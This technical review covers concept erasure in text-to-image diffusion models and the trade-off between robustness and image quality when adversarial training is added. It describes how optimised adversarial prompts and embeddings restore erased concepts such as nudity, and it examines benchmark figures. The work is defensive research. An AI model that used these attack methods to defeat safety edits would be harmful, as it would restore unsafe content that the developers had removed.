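# Adversarial training for unlearning in generative models: how robust erasure costs output quality

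## What concept erasure does and what adversarial training adds

Concept erasure, also called unlearning, alters a trained generative model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity, a living painter's style or a kind of object. Most of the work concerns text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. It began because anyone can switch off an output filter once a model's weights are published, and retraining on cleaned data is expensive and only partly effective. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained for 150,000 GPU-hours on data filtered to remove explicit images. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from the older version 1.4.

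Changing the weights of a finished model takes far less compute than retraining it and leaves no filter to disable. Some erasure methods edit the weights with a direct formula or steer the model while it generates; others fine-tune it. According to *TEA* (2026), the first group remains vulnerable to prompts written to get around the erasure, while fine-tuning risks worse images on unrelated prompts. Adversarial training is a form of fine-tuning that repeatedly searches for prompts that defeat the erasure and trains the model against them. This makes the erasure harder to undo, but often makes the model worse at drawing everything else.

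### From a prompt to an image

Stable Diffusion consists of a text encoder, a denoiser and a decoder. The text encoder turns the prompt into a set of vectors. The denoiser is a neural network (a U-Net) that works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. Generation starts from a latent of pure random noise. At each step, the denoiser takes in the current latent, the text vectors and the step number, and predicts the noise in the latent. The sampling routine removes some of that noise and passes the result to the next step. After the last step, the decoder expands the latent into pixels.

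Training teaches the denoiser that one prediction. The developer takes an image $x$ with its caption $c$, adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the latent in an amount that depends on a time step $t$, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c),\,t,\,\epsilon}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the noised latent, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c)$ is the network's prediction of the noise given the caption $c$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images, time steps and draws of noise. The loss has no term for any particular concept. What the model has learned about churches affects the noise it predicts when the prompt contains the word "church", so a method that erases churches has to change that prediction.

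Generation normally exaggerates the difference. In classifier-free guidance, the denoiser predicts the noise twice at every step, once with the prompt and once with a blank prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler combines the two:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)+\alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)\big],\qquad \alpha>1$$

The bracket is the direction in which the prompt moves the prediction. Multiplying it by $\alpha$ gives images that follow the prompt more closely.

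### Erased Stable Diffusion

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, runs this guidance in reverse and fixes the result in the weights. It starts from a statement about probabilities. An image should become less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c_e$:

$$P_\theta(x)\;\propto\;\frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c_e\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

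where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule rewrites the denominator in terms of $P_{\theta_0}(x\mid c_e)$ and $P_{\theta_0}(x)$, and taking the gradient of the logarithm turns the quotient into a difference. In a diffusion model the predicted noise stands in for that gradient, up to a scaling factor. The statement about probabilities therefore becomes a statement about noise that a developer can train on:

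$$\ell_{\mathrm{ESD}}(\theta,c_e)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c_e)-\big(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid\varnothing)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid\varnothing)]\big)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

The first term is what the model being trained predicts when the prompt names the concept. Everything after the minus sign is the target, computed with a frozen copy of the original model. It is the frozen model's prediction for a blank prompt, minus $\eta$ times the change that naming the concept would make to that prediction.

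The value of $\eta$ sets the position of that target. With $\eta=0$, the model would learn to treat the concept's name as a blank prompt. With $\eta=1$, the usual setting, the target is as far from the blank prediction as the concept's own prediction is, but in the opposite direction. Larger values move it farther away. If fine-tuning has not changed the blank prediction, guidance at generation time multiplies the target's displacement from that prediction by $\alpha$.

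ESD pushes the model's output away from the erased concept, such as Van Gogh's style, without specifying what to draw instead. *All but One* (2023) found that this often produces something completely unrelated to the erased concept, and that images of other things lose some of their layout and meaning.

In each training step, the model in training partly denoises a random latent under the concept's prompt. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with the concept and once without it. These two predictions give the target, and a gradient step moves the trained model's prediction towards it. Gandikota and colleagues take 1,000 such steps with a batch size of one, and they need no images, only the concept's name. These modest requirements help to explain why ESD is still in use. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which deals with the newer flow-matching models, uses it as a baseline.

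Even without adversarial training, thorough erasure with this method can conflict with output quality. *CRCE* (2025) identifies one limitation: the loss includes only the erased concept, not closely related concepts or unrelated subjects. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that, for entire object classes and some artistic styles, the method can force a choice between erasing the concept completely and leaving other concepts unchanged.

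### Where plain erasure fails

ESD fixes the model's response to one prompt, and users type others. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 after ESD had erased nudity from it, on prompts for which the original model had produced nudity every time. The erased model still failed on 20.42% of them as written. When an attack called UnlearnDiffAtk optimised a few extra tokens for each prompt, the share rose to 76.05%. (The main comparison in the same paper puts ESD at 73.24% under that attack. The gap is too small to affect the point.)

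Even the first number is worrying, since nobody was trying to defeat the model. Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They compared the noise that the model predicts for "nudity" and four related words before and after ESD. The predictions changed a lot for "nudity" and "naked", but hardly at all for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". Distances between noise predictions are an indirect measure, and they measured them at a single time step, but the pattern fits a method that trains on one word and leaves related words largely unaffected.

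An attacker has no need to guess at synonyms. An adversarial prompt is a prompt, or its numerical embedding, that an optimiser has altered until the erased concept returns. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write the search as

$$\min_{c'\ \text{near}\ c}\;\ell_{\mathrm{atk}}(\theta,c')=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c')-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid c)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

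The first prediction is the erased model's response to the altered prompt $c'$, and the second is the original model's response to the plain prompt $c$. When the loss is small, the erased model responds to $c'$ much as the original responded to $c$, so the knowledge was still in the weights and erasure had only stopped the plain prompt from retrieving it. "Near" can mean a limit on how many tokens the attack may change, or on how far it may shift the vectors that represent them. A search over vectors has more options, because the result does not have to correspond to anything a person could type.

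The definition also shows the limits of what a defence against adversarial prompts can guarantee. *VisualErase* (2026) describes attacks that began with searches over words, moved on to embeddings, and now include probes that recover the concept without any text. A model can resist every prompt in a test and still retain the concept in a form that such a probe can detect.

### Adversarial training as two nested problems

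Adversarial training comes from image classification, where developers train a classifier on images altered to fool its current version. Zhang and colleagues brought the idea to concept erasure in a method they named AdvUnlearn. They write it as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta\;\ell_u(\theta,c^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c^*=\arg\min_{c'\ \text{near}\ c_e}\ell_{\mathrm{atk}}(\theta,c')$$

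The inner problem finds the prompt $c^*$ that best restores the original prediction in the current model. The outer problem changes the weights to erase the concept at that prompt too. The outer loss $\ell_u$ can be the ESD loss, alone or with further terms.

Each iteration begins with the model's weights fixed. The algorithm draws a random vector in the token embedding space and places it before the concept's prompt. It then adjusts the vector in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the attack loss, and takes 30 steps in the standard setting. The resulting prompt targets the weaknesses of the current version of the model.

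The algorithm then holds the prompt fixed and updates the model's weights. It computes the ESD loss at the adversarial prompt and adds a penalty for any departure from the original model on a small batch of unrelated prompts, drawn from the retain set. It takes one gradient step on the sum. The next iteration starts with a new random vector, because the update may have fixed the weakness that the last prompt exploited and created a different one. A full run has 1,000 iterations, so it takes 30,000 attack steps to make 1,000 model updates.

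Zhang and colleagues write the outer loss as the ESD loss with $c^*$ in place of $c_e$. An implementation that followed this literally would put the adversarial prompt into the target as well as the trained model's input. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, AdvUnlearn gives the adversarial prompt only to the trained model and keeps ESD's target, which the frozen model computes from the original concept. The second reading is easier to defend because the search fitted $c^*$ to the edited model, and the original model may not associate it with the concept at all.

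Zhang and colleagues use different losses for the attacker and the defender. Standard adversarial training is a min-max game over a single loss, $\min_\theta\max_{c'}\ell(\theta,c')$, where the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss. Separate losses suit erasure better because an attacker that simply maximised the ESD loss would look for any prompt whose predicted noise is far from the ESD target, and many such predictions don't depict the concept. Incoherent images would count as successful attacks, and the defender would train against prompts that pose no threat. The attack loss avoids this by rewarding only prompts that bring back the original model's prediction. Separate losses also let a developer change the erasure target without changing what the attack searches for.

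In a min-max game solved exactly, a low loss at the attacker's best prompt guarantees a loss at least as low at every other permitted prompt. Using two separate losses gives up that guarantee, though it would be weak in practice anyway because 30 gradient steps do not solve the inner problem exactly. Robustness therefore has to be tested, preferably with an attack that was not used in training.

In Zhang and colleagues' nudity test, adding only the inner search to ESD cut the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk from 73.24% to 43.48% but visibly reduced image quality. When the retain-set penalty was included and the denoiser was the part trained, the attack succeeded 64.79% of the time. Adversarial training therefore helps, but it can leave much of the vulnerability in place, and how much remains depends heavily on choices that the two-level formula does not specify.

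The adversary in AdvUnlearn is a short search over prompt vectors that starts afresh at every iteration and keeps nothing from earlier ones. It differs from the adversary in a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is a second network called the discriminator. The discriminator is trained to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. AdvUnlearn has no such network.

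### Erasure, robustness and retention

Claims that an erasure method "works" can refer to any of three things. Erasure on ordinary prompts means that the model doesn't generate the concept when people ask for it, or for something close to it, in normal language. Robustness means that the model still doesn't generate it when an optimiser has altered the prompt to bring it back. Retention is how well the model still handles unrelated requests. Researchers usually measure the first two by the share of prompts that bring the concept back (under attack, the attack success rate, or ASR), and the third by FID, which compares generated with real images, and by CLIP score, which compares images with their prompts.

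The first two can differ widely in a single model, as ESD's 20.42% and 76.05% do. Retention can diverge from both. In the nudity tests of Zhang and colleagues, a method called Forget-Me-Not left image quality almost unchanged, but the attack succeeded on 97.89% of prompts. With EraseDiff, another erasure method, the attack succeeded on only 2.11%, but the model produced much the same image whatever the prompt. A model that can hardly draw anything is very robust, so an attack success rate is of little use without a measure of retention.

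Separating the three takes some judgement. Li and colleagues define robustness as resistance to reactivation "even under semantically related prompts", which would include plain synonyms. It seems better to count a synonym that no optimiser produced as an ordinary prompt, since a user may type it without intending an attack. Failure on such a prompt is primarily a problem with erasure rather than security.

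It is also unclear how much a model should retain of concepts close to the erased one. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style by training the layers of the denoiser that do not read the prompt, traces of that style also disappeared from images in the manner of many other artists. Developers cannot use a score to decide afterwards whether this is thorough erasure or damage, because the answer depends on what they meant to remove.

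## Measuring robustness and output quality together

To measure robustness, evaluators take prompts that made the original model draw the erased concept, attack the erased model on each one, and use an image classifier to count how often the concept comes back. To measure output quality, they have the same erased model draw about 10,000 images from the captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with written descriptions, and compute FID and CLIP score on those images. Zhang and colleagues followed this procedure for AdvUnlearn, and later papers on robust erasure use versions of it that differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

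### Counting recoveries under attack

For nudity, Zhang and colleagues took their test prompts from I2P, a public collection of prompts that lead diffusion models to unsafe images. For objects, GPT-4 wrote 50 prompts per class, and the team checked that unedited Stable Diffusion could draw the object from them. UnlearnDiffAtk places its optimised tokens before each prompt, five for nudity and three for styles and objects. A classifier then inspects the resulting image. For nudity this is the detector NudeNet, for styles a vision transformer fine-tuned on the WikiArt collection of paintings, and for objects a standard ImageNet classifier. With $n$ prompts,

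$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[h(G_\theta(c_i^*))=1\big]$$

where $c_i^*$ is the $i$-th prompt after the attack, $G_\theta$ is the erased model, and $h$ equals 1 when the classifier finds the concept.

The measured attack success rate (ASR) depends on the attack as much as on the model. Zhang and colleagues ran five attacks on the same AdvUnlearn nudity model. PEZ and PH2P, which search for whole prompts made of real tokens, succeeded on 3.52% and 5.63% of prompts. P4D reached 19.72%, UnlearnDiffAtk 21.13%, and CCE, which learns a new embedding from pictures of the concept, 39.44%. An ASR is therefore a lower bound on the success rate a determined attacker could reach.

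A high success rate under CCE can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues point out that the technique behind CCE can make a model draw objects that were not in its training data. Some of CCE's successes may therefore come from teaching the model the concept again, and those successes are weak evidence of how well the erasure worked.

Classifier errors also matter, because each recovery the classifier misses lowers the ASR. In *UNLEARNCANVAS*, a benchmark whose team overlaps with AdvUnlearn's, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.0 on WikiArt and ran a style classifier on the output. It identified the right style for 56.7% of the generated images, compared with 85.4% of WikiArt's test images. The AdvUnlearn style test uses the same kind of classifier. That classifier recognised every Van Gogh-style image the original model generated from the test prompts, which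 limits the problem, but it could still miss the style if it returned in a slightly altered form.

Even the same model on the same prompts can give different nudity counts. *BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026), which introduces an erasure method without adversarial training, ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on all 4,703 I2P prompts without any attack. It counted 743 detections at a NudeNet threshold of 0.6, while the 2023 ESD paper counted 796. The threshold, the detector's version or the random seeds could explain the gap.

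### What FID and CLIP score measure

To compute FID, the evaluator passes the generated images and a set of real photographs through Inception, an image-classification network that turns each picture into a vector of features. The mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those vectors summarise each set, and FID is the distance between the two summaries:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

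with $r$ for the real images and $g$ for the generated ones. It is zero when the means and covariances coincide.

Retention is about whether the erased model still does what the original did. FID compares each model's images with photographs, not with the other model's images, so an edit can lower (improve) the score. Zhang and colleagues measured an FID of 16.70 for the original model and 16.31 after UCE, a method that edits weights by formula, had removed Van Gogh's style. Forget-Me-Not reached 16.14 after removing garbage trucks. These drops don't show that the edited models draw kitchens and buses better. A slight shift in colour or composition towards COCO's photographs would produce such a drop, and so would chance variation in the sampled images.

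FID also ignores the captions. If a model drew every caption's picture under some other caption, its FID would stay the same. CLIP score covers this gap. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption land close together in a common space. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, averaged over the test set:

$$\mathrm{CLIP\ score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos\big(E_{\mathrm{img}}(x_j),\,E_{\mathrm{txt}}(c_j)\big)$$

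Some papers multiply the CLIP score by 100, but all figures here use the unscaled cosine similarity. The score barely reflects sharpness or variety, and a dull picture of the right object can score well.

FID and CLIP score can disagree in either direction. When Miksa and colleagues removed nudity from the newer image model Flux.1 [dev], FID worsened from 21.32 to 31.11 while CLIP score hardly changed, from 0.3087 to 0.3084. They argue that FID registers any shift in overall appearance and cannot separate it from a change of meaning. That description of FID is right, though it also favors their method, which does badly on FID. In their Stable Diffusion results, the erasure method MACE shows the opposite pattern, with a better FID than the original model (13.42 against 14.10) but a clearly worse CLIP score (0.2941 against 0.3134).

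How well AdvUnlearn appears to preserve output quality depends on the measure. In the nudity test of Zhang and colleagues, its text-encoder version has an FID of 19.34, close to ESD's 18.18 and far from the 33.62 of SalUn, a method that fine-tunes only the weights most closely tied to the concept. The three methods rank in the same order on CLIP score, but AdvUnlearn (0.290) is closer to SalUn (0.287) than to ESD (0.302). Zhang and colleagues describe both of AdvUnlearn's quality scores as significantly better than SalUn's, which is fair for FID but hard to defend for a CLIP score difference of 0.003.

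The differences look small partly because the scale is narrow. Even EraseDiff's nudity model, which generates images unrelated to its prompts, scores 0.180. If we treat that score as a rough zero and the original model's 0.311 as the top, AdvUnlearn has lost about 16% of the usable range and ESD about 7%.

Later measurements show the same pattern. AdvUnlearn has the lowest CLIP score of the seven erased models that Miksa and colleagues attacked. It also has the lowest of nine in the nudity results of *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026), which introduces the erasure method PARSE, although two of the nine have a worse FID. Both papers borrow from the same earlier test set-up, so their results may not be fully independent. The pattern is still plausible, because this version of AdvUnlearn alters the component that processes the prompt. Damage there should appear first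 in how well images follow their prompts, which CLIP score measures and FID does not.

### Comparing pairs of scores

No single one of these numbers can rank the models. The nudity results of Zhang and colleagues, in order of falling ASR, are as follows:

| Model | ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 16.70 | 0.311 |
| UCE | 79.58% | 17.10 | 0.309 |
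| ESD | 73.24% | 18.18 | 0.302 |
| AdvUnlearn (text encoder) | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |
| SalUn | 11.27% | 33.62 | 0.287 |
| ScissorHands | 7.04% | 128.53 | 0.235 |
| EraseDiff | 2.11% | 233.31 | 0.180 |

One model dominates another when it is at least as good on both robustness and quality and better on one of them. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front, which is the usual way to compare options with two competing goals. In the table, ASR falls and FID rises with every row from the unedited model to EraseDiff, so no model dominates another and all of them are on the front.

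A front can remove models that another model beats on both measures, such as AdvUnlearn's denoiser version (64.79%, 19.88), which is worse than the text-encoder version on each. It also removes ScissorHands, another method that picks out the weights most sensitive to the concept, once the comparison includes plain ESD applied to the text encoder (3.52%, 59.10). EraseDiff stays on the front because no other model has so low an ASR, but a model that drew nothing would stay on it too.

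A developer therefore needs to set a maximum FID or a minimum CLIP score, then choose the most robust model that meets it. Zhang and colleagues apply such a limit informally when they leave ScissorHands and EraseDiff out of their main nudity comparison for having FIDs above 100. The developer has to set the limit before seeing the results, because it determines which model is chosen. Among the seven models above, a maximum FID of 19 selects ESD, 20 selects AdvUnlearn, and 35 selects SalUn. A minimum CLIP score of 0.300 rules out AdvUnlearn and makes ESD the choice again. Because the two measures disagree, it seems wise to set a limit on each.

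Folding everything into one score does not avoid the decision. Saha and colleagues propose the Balanced Erasure Utility Score (BEUS), the harmonic mean of two rescaled measures:

$$A=1-\frac{\mathrm{ASR}}{100},\qquad F=\frac{1}{1+\log(1+\mathrm{FID})},\qquad \mathrm{BEUS}=\frac{2AF}{A+F}$$

A harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, so a ruined model should score badly, but the logarithm shrinks differences in FID too much for this to work. With natural logarithms, going from ESD's FID of 18.18 to EraseDiff's 233.31 lowers $F$ only from 0.25 to 0.15. Applied to the table above, the formula gives AdvUnlearn 0.38, SalUn 0.35, ScissorHands 0.29, EraseDiff 0.27 and ESD 0.26. It correctly ranks AdvUnlearn first, but it also ranks EraseDiff, whose images don't match their prompts, above ESD, whose images are nearly as good as the original model's.

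### How much a percentage can bear

Zhang and colleagues report nudity rates to two decimals, which is more precision than the test supports. They don't state the number of nudity prompts, but nearly all their rates correspond to whole numbers out of 142: 21.13% is 30 prompts, 64.79% is 92, and 73.24% is 104. The 43.48% for ESD with adversarial training alone does not fit, since 61 and 62 prompts give 42.96% and 43.66%. The total of 142 is therefore an inference that someone should confirm from the released code.

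If it is right, the usual formula gives the 95% margin of error:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2113\times 0.7887}{142}}\approx 0.067$$

AdvUnlearn's measured ASR of 21.13% is therefore consistent with a true rate between about 14% and 28%. That uncertainty is too small to explain the gap to ESD, but it could often explain smaller gaps. Li and colleagues report an ASR of 8.45% for their method AEGIS and 11.27% for SalUn, which on 142 prompts is 12 recoveries against 16. Because both models are tested on the same prompts, a paired test could detect smaller differences than the formula above. But even if AEGIS had blocked four of SalUn's recoveries and allowed no new ones, an exact sign test would give $p=0.125$. The evidence that AEGIS improves on SalUn is much stronger for FID, where it scores 17.43 against 33.62.

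The same caution applies to explanations. AdvUnlearn's ASR is slightly lower under P4D than under UnlearnDiffAtk, which Zhang and colleagues say is expected because P4D uses the loss that AdvUnlearn trains against. But the difference is only two prompts, and ESD and UCE, which had no adversarial training, also have lower ASRs under P4D, by two and four points respectively.

Style tests appear to use even fewer prompts. Every Van Gogh rate in the AdvUnlearn paper is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 prompts, the number the paper states for its object tests. With 50 prompts, AdvUnlearn's 2% is one recovered painting, and a 95% interval suited to small counts runs from about 0.4% to 10.5%. ESD's 36% is 18 paintings, with an interval of roughly 24% to 50%, so AdvUnlearn's advantage holds. A reported zero on 50 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. All these margins cover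 only the choice of prompts. A second training run or another random start for the attack would add variation, which the comparison tables don't show because they give one value per model.

### Why tables from different papers cannot be merged

Four papers give a nudity result for AdvUnlearn under UnlearnDiffAtk, and the rates run from 3.40% to 64.79%.

| Paper | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | ASR, CCE | FID | CLIP score | FID of the original model |
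|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 21.13% | 39.44% | 19.34 | 0.290 | 16.70 |
| Li and colleagues | 64.79% | – | 19.34 | 0.290 | 16.70 |
| Miksa and colleagues | 3.40% | 66.31% | 15.84 | 0.2927 | 14.13 |
| Saha and colleagues | 5.42% | 67.68% | 15.82 | 0.2823 | 14.23 |

The second row combines results from two different versions of AdvUnlearn. Li and colleagues state that all their baselines train the denoiser, and the ASR of 64.79% matches what Zhang and colleagues published for AdvUnlearn's denoiser version. The FID and CLIP score, however, belong to the text-encoder version. The row therefore pairs the weaker robustness of one model with the low CLIP score of the other. AEGIS still outperforms the text-encoder version on all three measures when that version's own ASR is used, but its lead in ASR shrinks from 56 points to 13.

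The low rates are harder to explain. Miksa and colleagues follow the test set-up of STEREO, another adversarial erasure method. Most rates in their table are consistent with a set of about 95 prompts, and the original model produces nudity on only 74.73% of them without an attack and 90.27% with one. The prompts that Zhang and colleagues used all produce nudity on the original model. Using less productive prompts should lower every method's rate, and ESD's does fall, from 73.24% to 43.15%. But that is a drop of less than half, while AdvUnlearn's rate falls to a sixth of its earlier value. Under CCE, the rate instead rises from 39.44% to 66.31%. Differences in detector thresholds, attack length and the exact copy of the model could all contribute, but their effects can't be separated using the published tables.

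Quality scores are also hard to compare across papers. Miksa and colleagues list an FID of 15.84 for AdvUnlearn, which is better than the score Zhang and colleagues report for the unedited model. FID tends to fall as the number of images grows, so part of the difference may arise because Miksa and colleagues used 30,000 images in their main Stable Diffusion comparison and Zhang and colleagues used 10,000. The number of images cannot explain the last row, because Saha and colleagues used only 5,000. They describe their FID as a measure of the shift away from the unedited model, but their reference images were more likely photographs, because the unedited model should score far below 14.23 against its own images.

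Scores can be hard to reconcile even within one paper. In their attack comparison, Miksa and colleagues give ESD and UCE the same FID (14.49) and the same CLIP score (0.3132). In their comparison of ordinary erasure, UCE has an FID of 14.07 and a CLIP score of 0.3085, and the two variants of ESD have FIDs of 14.41 and 15.10. The most likely cause is a copying error.

Anyone choosing between methods should rerun them with the same prompts, detector threshold and number of images. If that is impractical, it is safest to compare the rows of a published table only with each other and with that table's result for the original model.

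### Testing concepts close to the erased one

COCO captions describe ordinary scenes, and an average over 10,000 of them is a poor measure of damage to the few concepts that erasure is most likely to affect. A developer who removes garbage trucks, for example, will want to know whether the model can still generate tow trucks.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues built UnlearnCanvas to measure such damage. They collected 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object and rendered every photograph in 60 artistic styles, so each image has both a style label and an object label. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the collection and trained a classifier to recognise both labels. The classifier identifies the style of generated images with 98% accuracy, so its results are open to much less doubt than those of WikiArt classifiers. After erasing one concept, they generate images for that concept and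 for all the others. Unlearning accuracy is the share of images for the erased concept that the classifier does not assign to it. In-domain retain accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly for other concepts of the same type, such as the remaining styles after one style is erased. Cross-domain retain accuracy is the same share for concepts of the other type.

The results show that methods with similar FIDs can differ widely in how well they preserve other content. Averaged over all erasures, ESD has an FID of 65.55 and SalUn 61.05. (These values are far higher than on COCO because the whole set-up differs.) After an object was erased, the classifier recognised other objects in 55.78% of ESD's images and styles in 44.23%, compared with 96.35% and 99.59% for SalUn. When prompted for an erased object, ESD mostly produced wavy textures that the classifier labelled "sea"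 or "trees", which count as successes under unlearning accuracy.

A harder test comes closer to the question of neighbours. The team erased single combinations, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, and checked three groups of prompts separately:

| Method | Combination erased | Same style, other objects | Same object, other styles | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 91.42% | 4.88% | 14.72% | 84.38% |
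| SalUn | 42.21% | 62.45% | 70.93% | 87.28% |

The two methods are almost equal on unrelated prompts, such as those from COCO, but ESD has lost nearly all its ability to generate concepts one step away from the target. Repeated erasure can reduce retention further. In a test that removed six styles one after another, UCE's average retain accuracy fell from 81.42% to 29.38% at the second removal, so a model needs a new retention test after each removal.

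UnlearnCanvas tests nine unlearning methods, none of them adversarially trained. Under the UnlearnDiffAtk attack, the unlearning accuracy of all nine fell below 60%. AdvUnlearn is not among the nine, so the benchmark does not measure its effect on neighbouring concepts. The ESD results are a reason to check that effect, because AdvUnlearn builds on ESD's loss.

Saha and colleagues compare 15 methods, including adversarially trained ones, by plotting FID and ASR for three erased concepts (nudity, Van Gogh's style and garbage trucks) under four attacks: UnlearnDiffAtk, CCE, paraphrases of the target, and prompts for neighbouring concepts. The last attack measures how often a prompt for a neighbour brings the erased concept back. It doesn't test retention, because a model that could no longer draw the neighbour at all would get a perfect score.

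Their evidence on retention comes from example images and a separate test. In the images, several methods fail to draw a tow truck after garbage trucks are erased, and most fail on "A photo of a person" after nudity is erased. These failures are significant, but there are too few images to show how common they are. The test covers five erasure targets, with about 40,000 retained concepts for each, and reports CLIP accuracy and LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. PARSE does better than its rivals on this test, but PARSE itself selected the concepts, and its edit specifically protects them. The concepts also include nearly everything in the text encoder's vocabulary that PARSE did not mark for erasure, so damage to a few dozen close neighbours of the target would barely change the average. For a single erased object, it would be more informative to name a dozen close neighbours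 in advance and count how often a classifier recognises each one before and after the erasure.

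## Why output quality falls when adversarial training is added

Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of adversarial training in their nudity test by adding the inner attack to ESD and changing nothing else. This cut the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk from 73.24% to 43.48%, but it also raised FID from 18.18 to 26.48. (They describe the fall in success rate as about 20%, but the values in their table differ by almost 30 percentage points.) ESD alone had raised FID by only 1.48 from the original model's 16.70, and adding the attack raised it by another 8.30.

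A third run included the retain-set penalty, or retention loss. FID fell back to 19.88, but ASR rose to 64.79%. The penalty removed about 80% of the extra damage and about 72% of the extra robustness. A good explanation therefore has to cover both why training against attacks harms images unrelated to nudity and why repairing that harm lets the attacks succeed again.

The experiment covers one concept, with one result per model and no CLIP score for the damaged model. Comparisons between methods support the same conclusion. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that DUO and STEREO, two methods built to resist attacks, are generally more robust than its own method but preserve other content much less well. This evidence is less clear because it comes from a paper proposing a competing method, and the methods differ in many ways besides their training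 against attacks.

### A loss with no protection for other content

The ESD loss includes only the erased concept, so training can lower the loss through weight changes that degrade other images, such as pictures of kitchens and buses. Zhang and colleagues offer this as a "potential explanation", and their third run supports it, since adding a term that protects other content restored most of the quality.

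But plain ESD has no such term either, and it did little damage. The term's absence explains why the harm goes uncorrected, but not where the additional harm comes from. One likely source is that the task never gets easier. In plain ESD, the prompt stays the same, so the loss shrinks as the model learns, and later updates have little left to correct. With an inner attack, each iteration brings a new prompt on which the current model still fails, so every update has something to correct and the weights can keep drifting throughout training.

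With protection in place, an adversarially trained model can even beat plain ESD on quality. The finished version of AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder and includes the retention loss, does so for five of the six concepts that Zhang and colleagues tested:

| Erased concept | ESD: ASR | ESD: FID | ESD: CLIP score | AdvUnlearn: ASR | AdvUnlearn: FID | AdvUnlearn: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
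| Van Gogh's style | 36% | 18.71 | 0.304 | 2% | 16.96 | 0.308 |
| Church | 60% | 20.95 | 0.300 | 6% | 18.06 | 0.305 |
| Garbage truck | 26% | 24.81 | 0.290 | 8% | 17.92 | 0.305 |
| Parachute | 58% | 21.40 | 0.299 | 14% | 17.78 | 0.306 |
| Tench (a fish) | 48% | 18.12 | 0.301 | 4% | 17.26 | 0.307 |
| Nudity | 73.24% | 18.18 | 0.302 | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |

The two methods differ in the inner attack, the retention loss and the part of the model they train, so the table cannot show how much each change contributes. It does show that a method can be more robust than ESD without producing worse images. The original model still has a better FID (16.70) and CLIP score (0.311) than AdvUnlearn in every row.

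Nudity is the exception, and Zhang and colleagues also used it for the experiment that isolated the effect of adversarial training. The loss of quality they measured may therefore be larger than it would be for a church or a fish. Part of the gap in the table could come from the weight on the retention loss, which they set to 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for the other concepts. Another possible reason is that nudity has more in common with ordinary pictures, many of which contain people.

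### Erasing a wider region

Plain ESD changes the model's response to one prompt, whereas a full run with the inner attack trains the model on up to 1,000 different prompts. Some of these may produce activations that the model also uses for unrelated concepts, and suppressing the erased concept there would partly suppress those concepts too.

A toy example illustrates how such damage could add up. (It is only an illustration, since a diffusion model is not linear.) Suppose that a vector $v$ of length 1 represents a concept the developer wants to keep, and that erasure removes $k$ directions $u_1,\dots,u_k$, all at right angles to one another. If $v$ has a component of 0.3 along each of them, what remains is

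$$v'=v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(v\cdot u_i)\,u_i,\qquad \lVert v'\rVert^2=1-0.09\,k$$

Removing one direction reduces the retained concept's squared length by 9%, removing two reduces it by 18%, and removing three reduces it by 27%. The loss depends on how varied the adversarial prompts are, because removing a second direction almost the same as the first would reduce the length by almost nothing more. A concept with no component along any of the directions would lose nothing.

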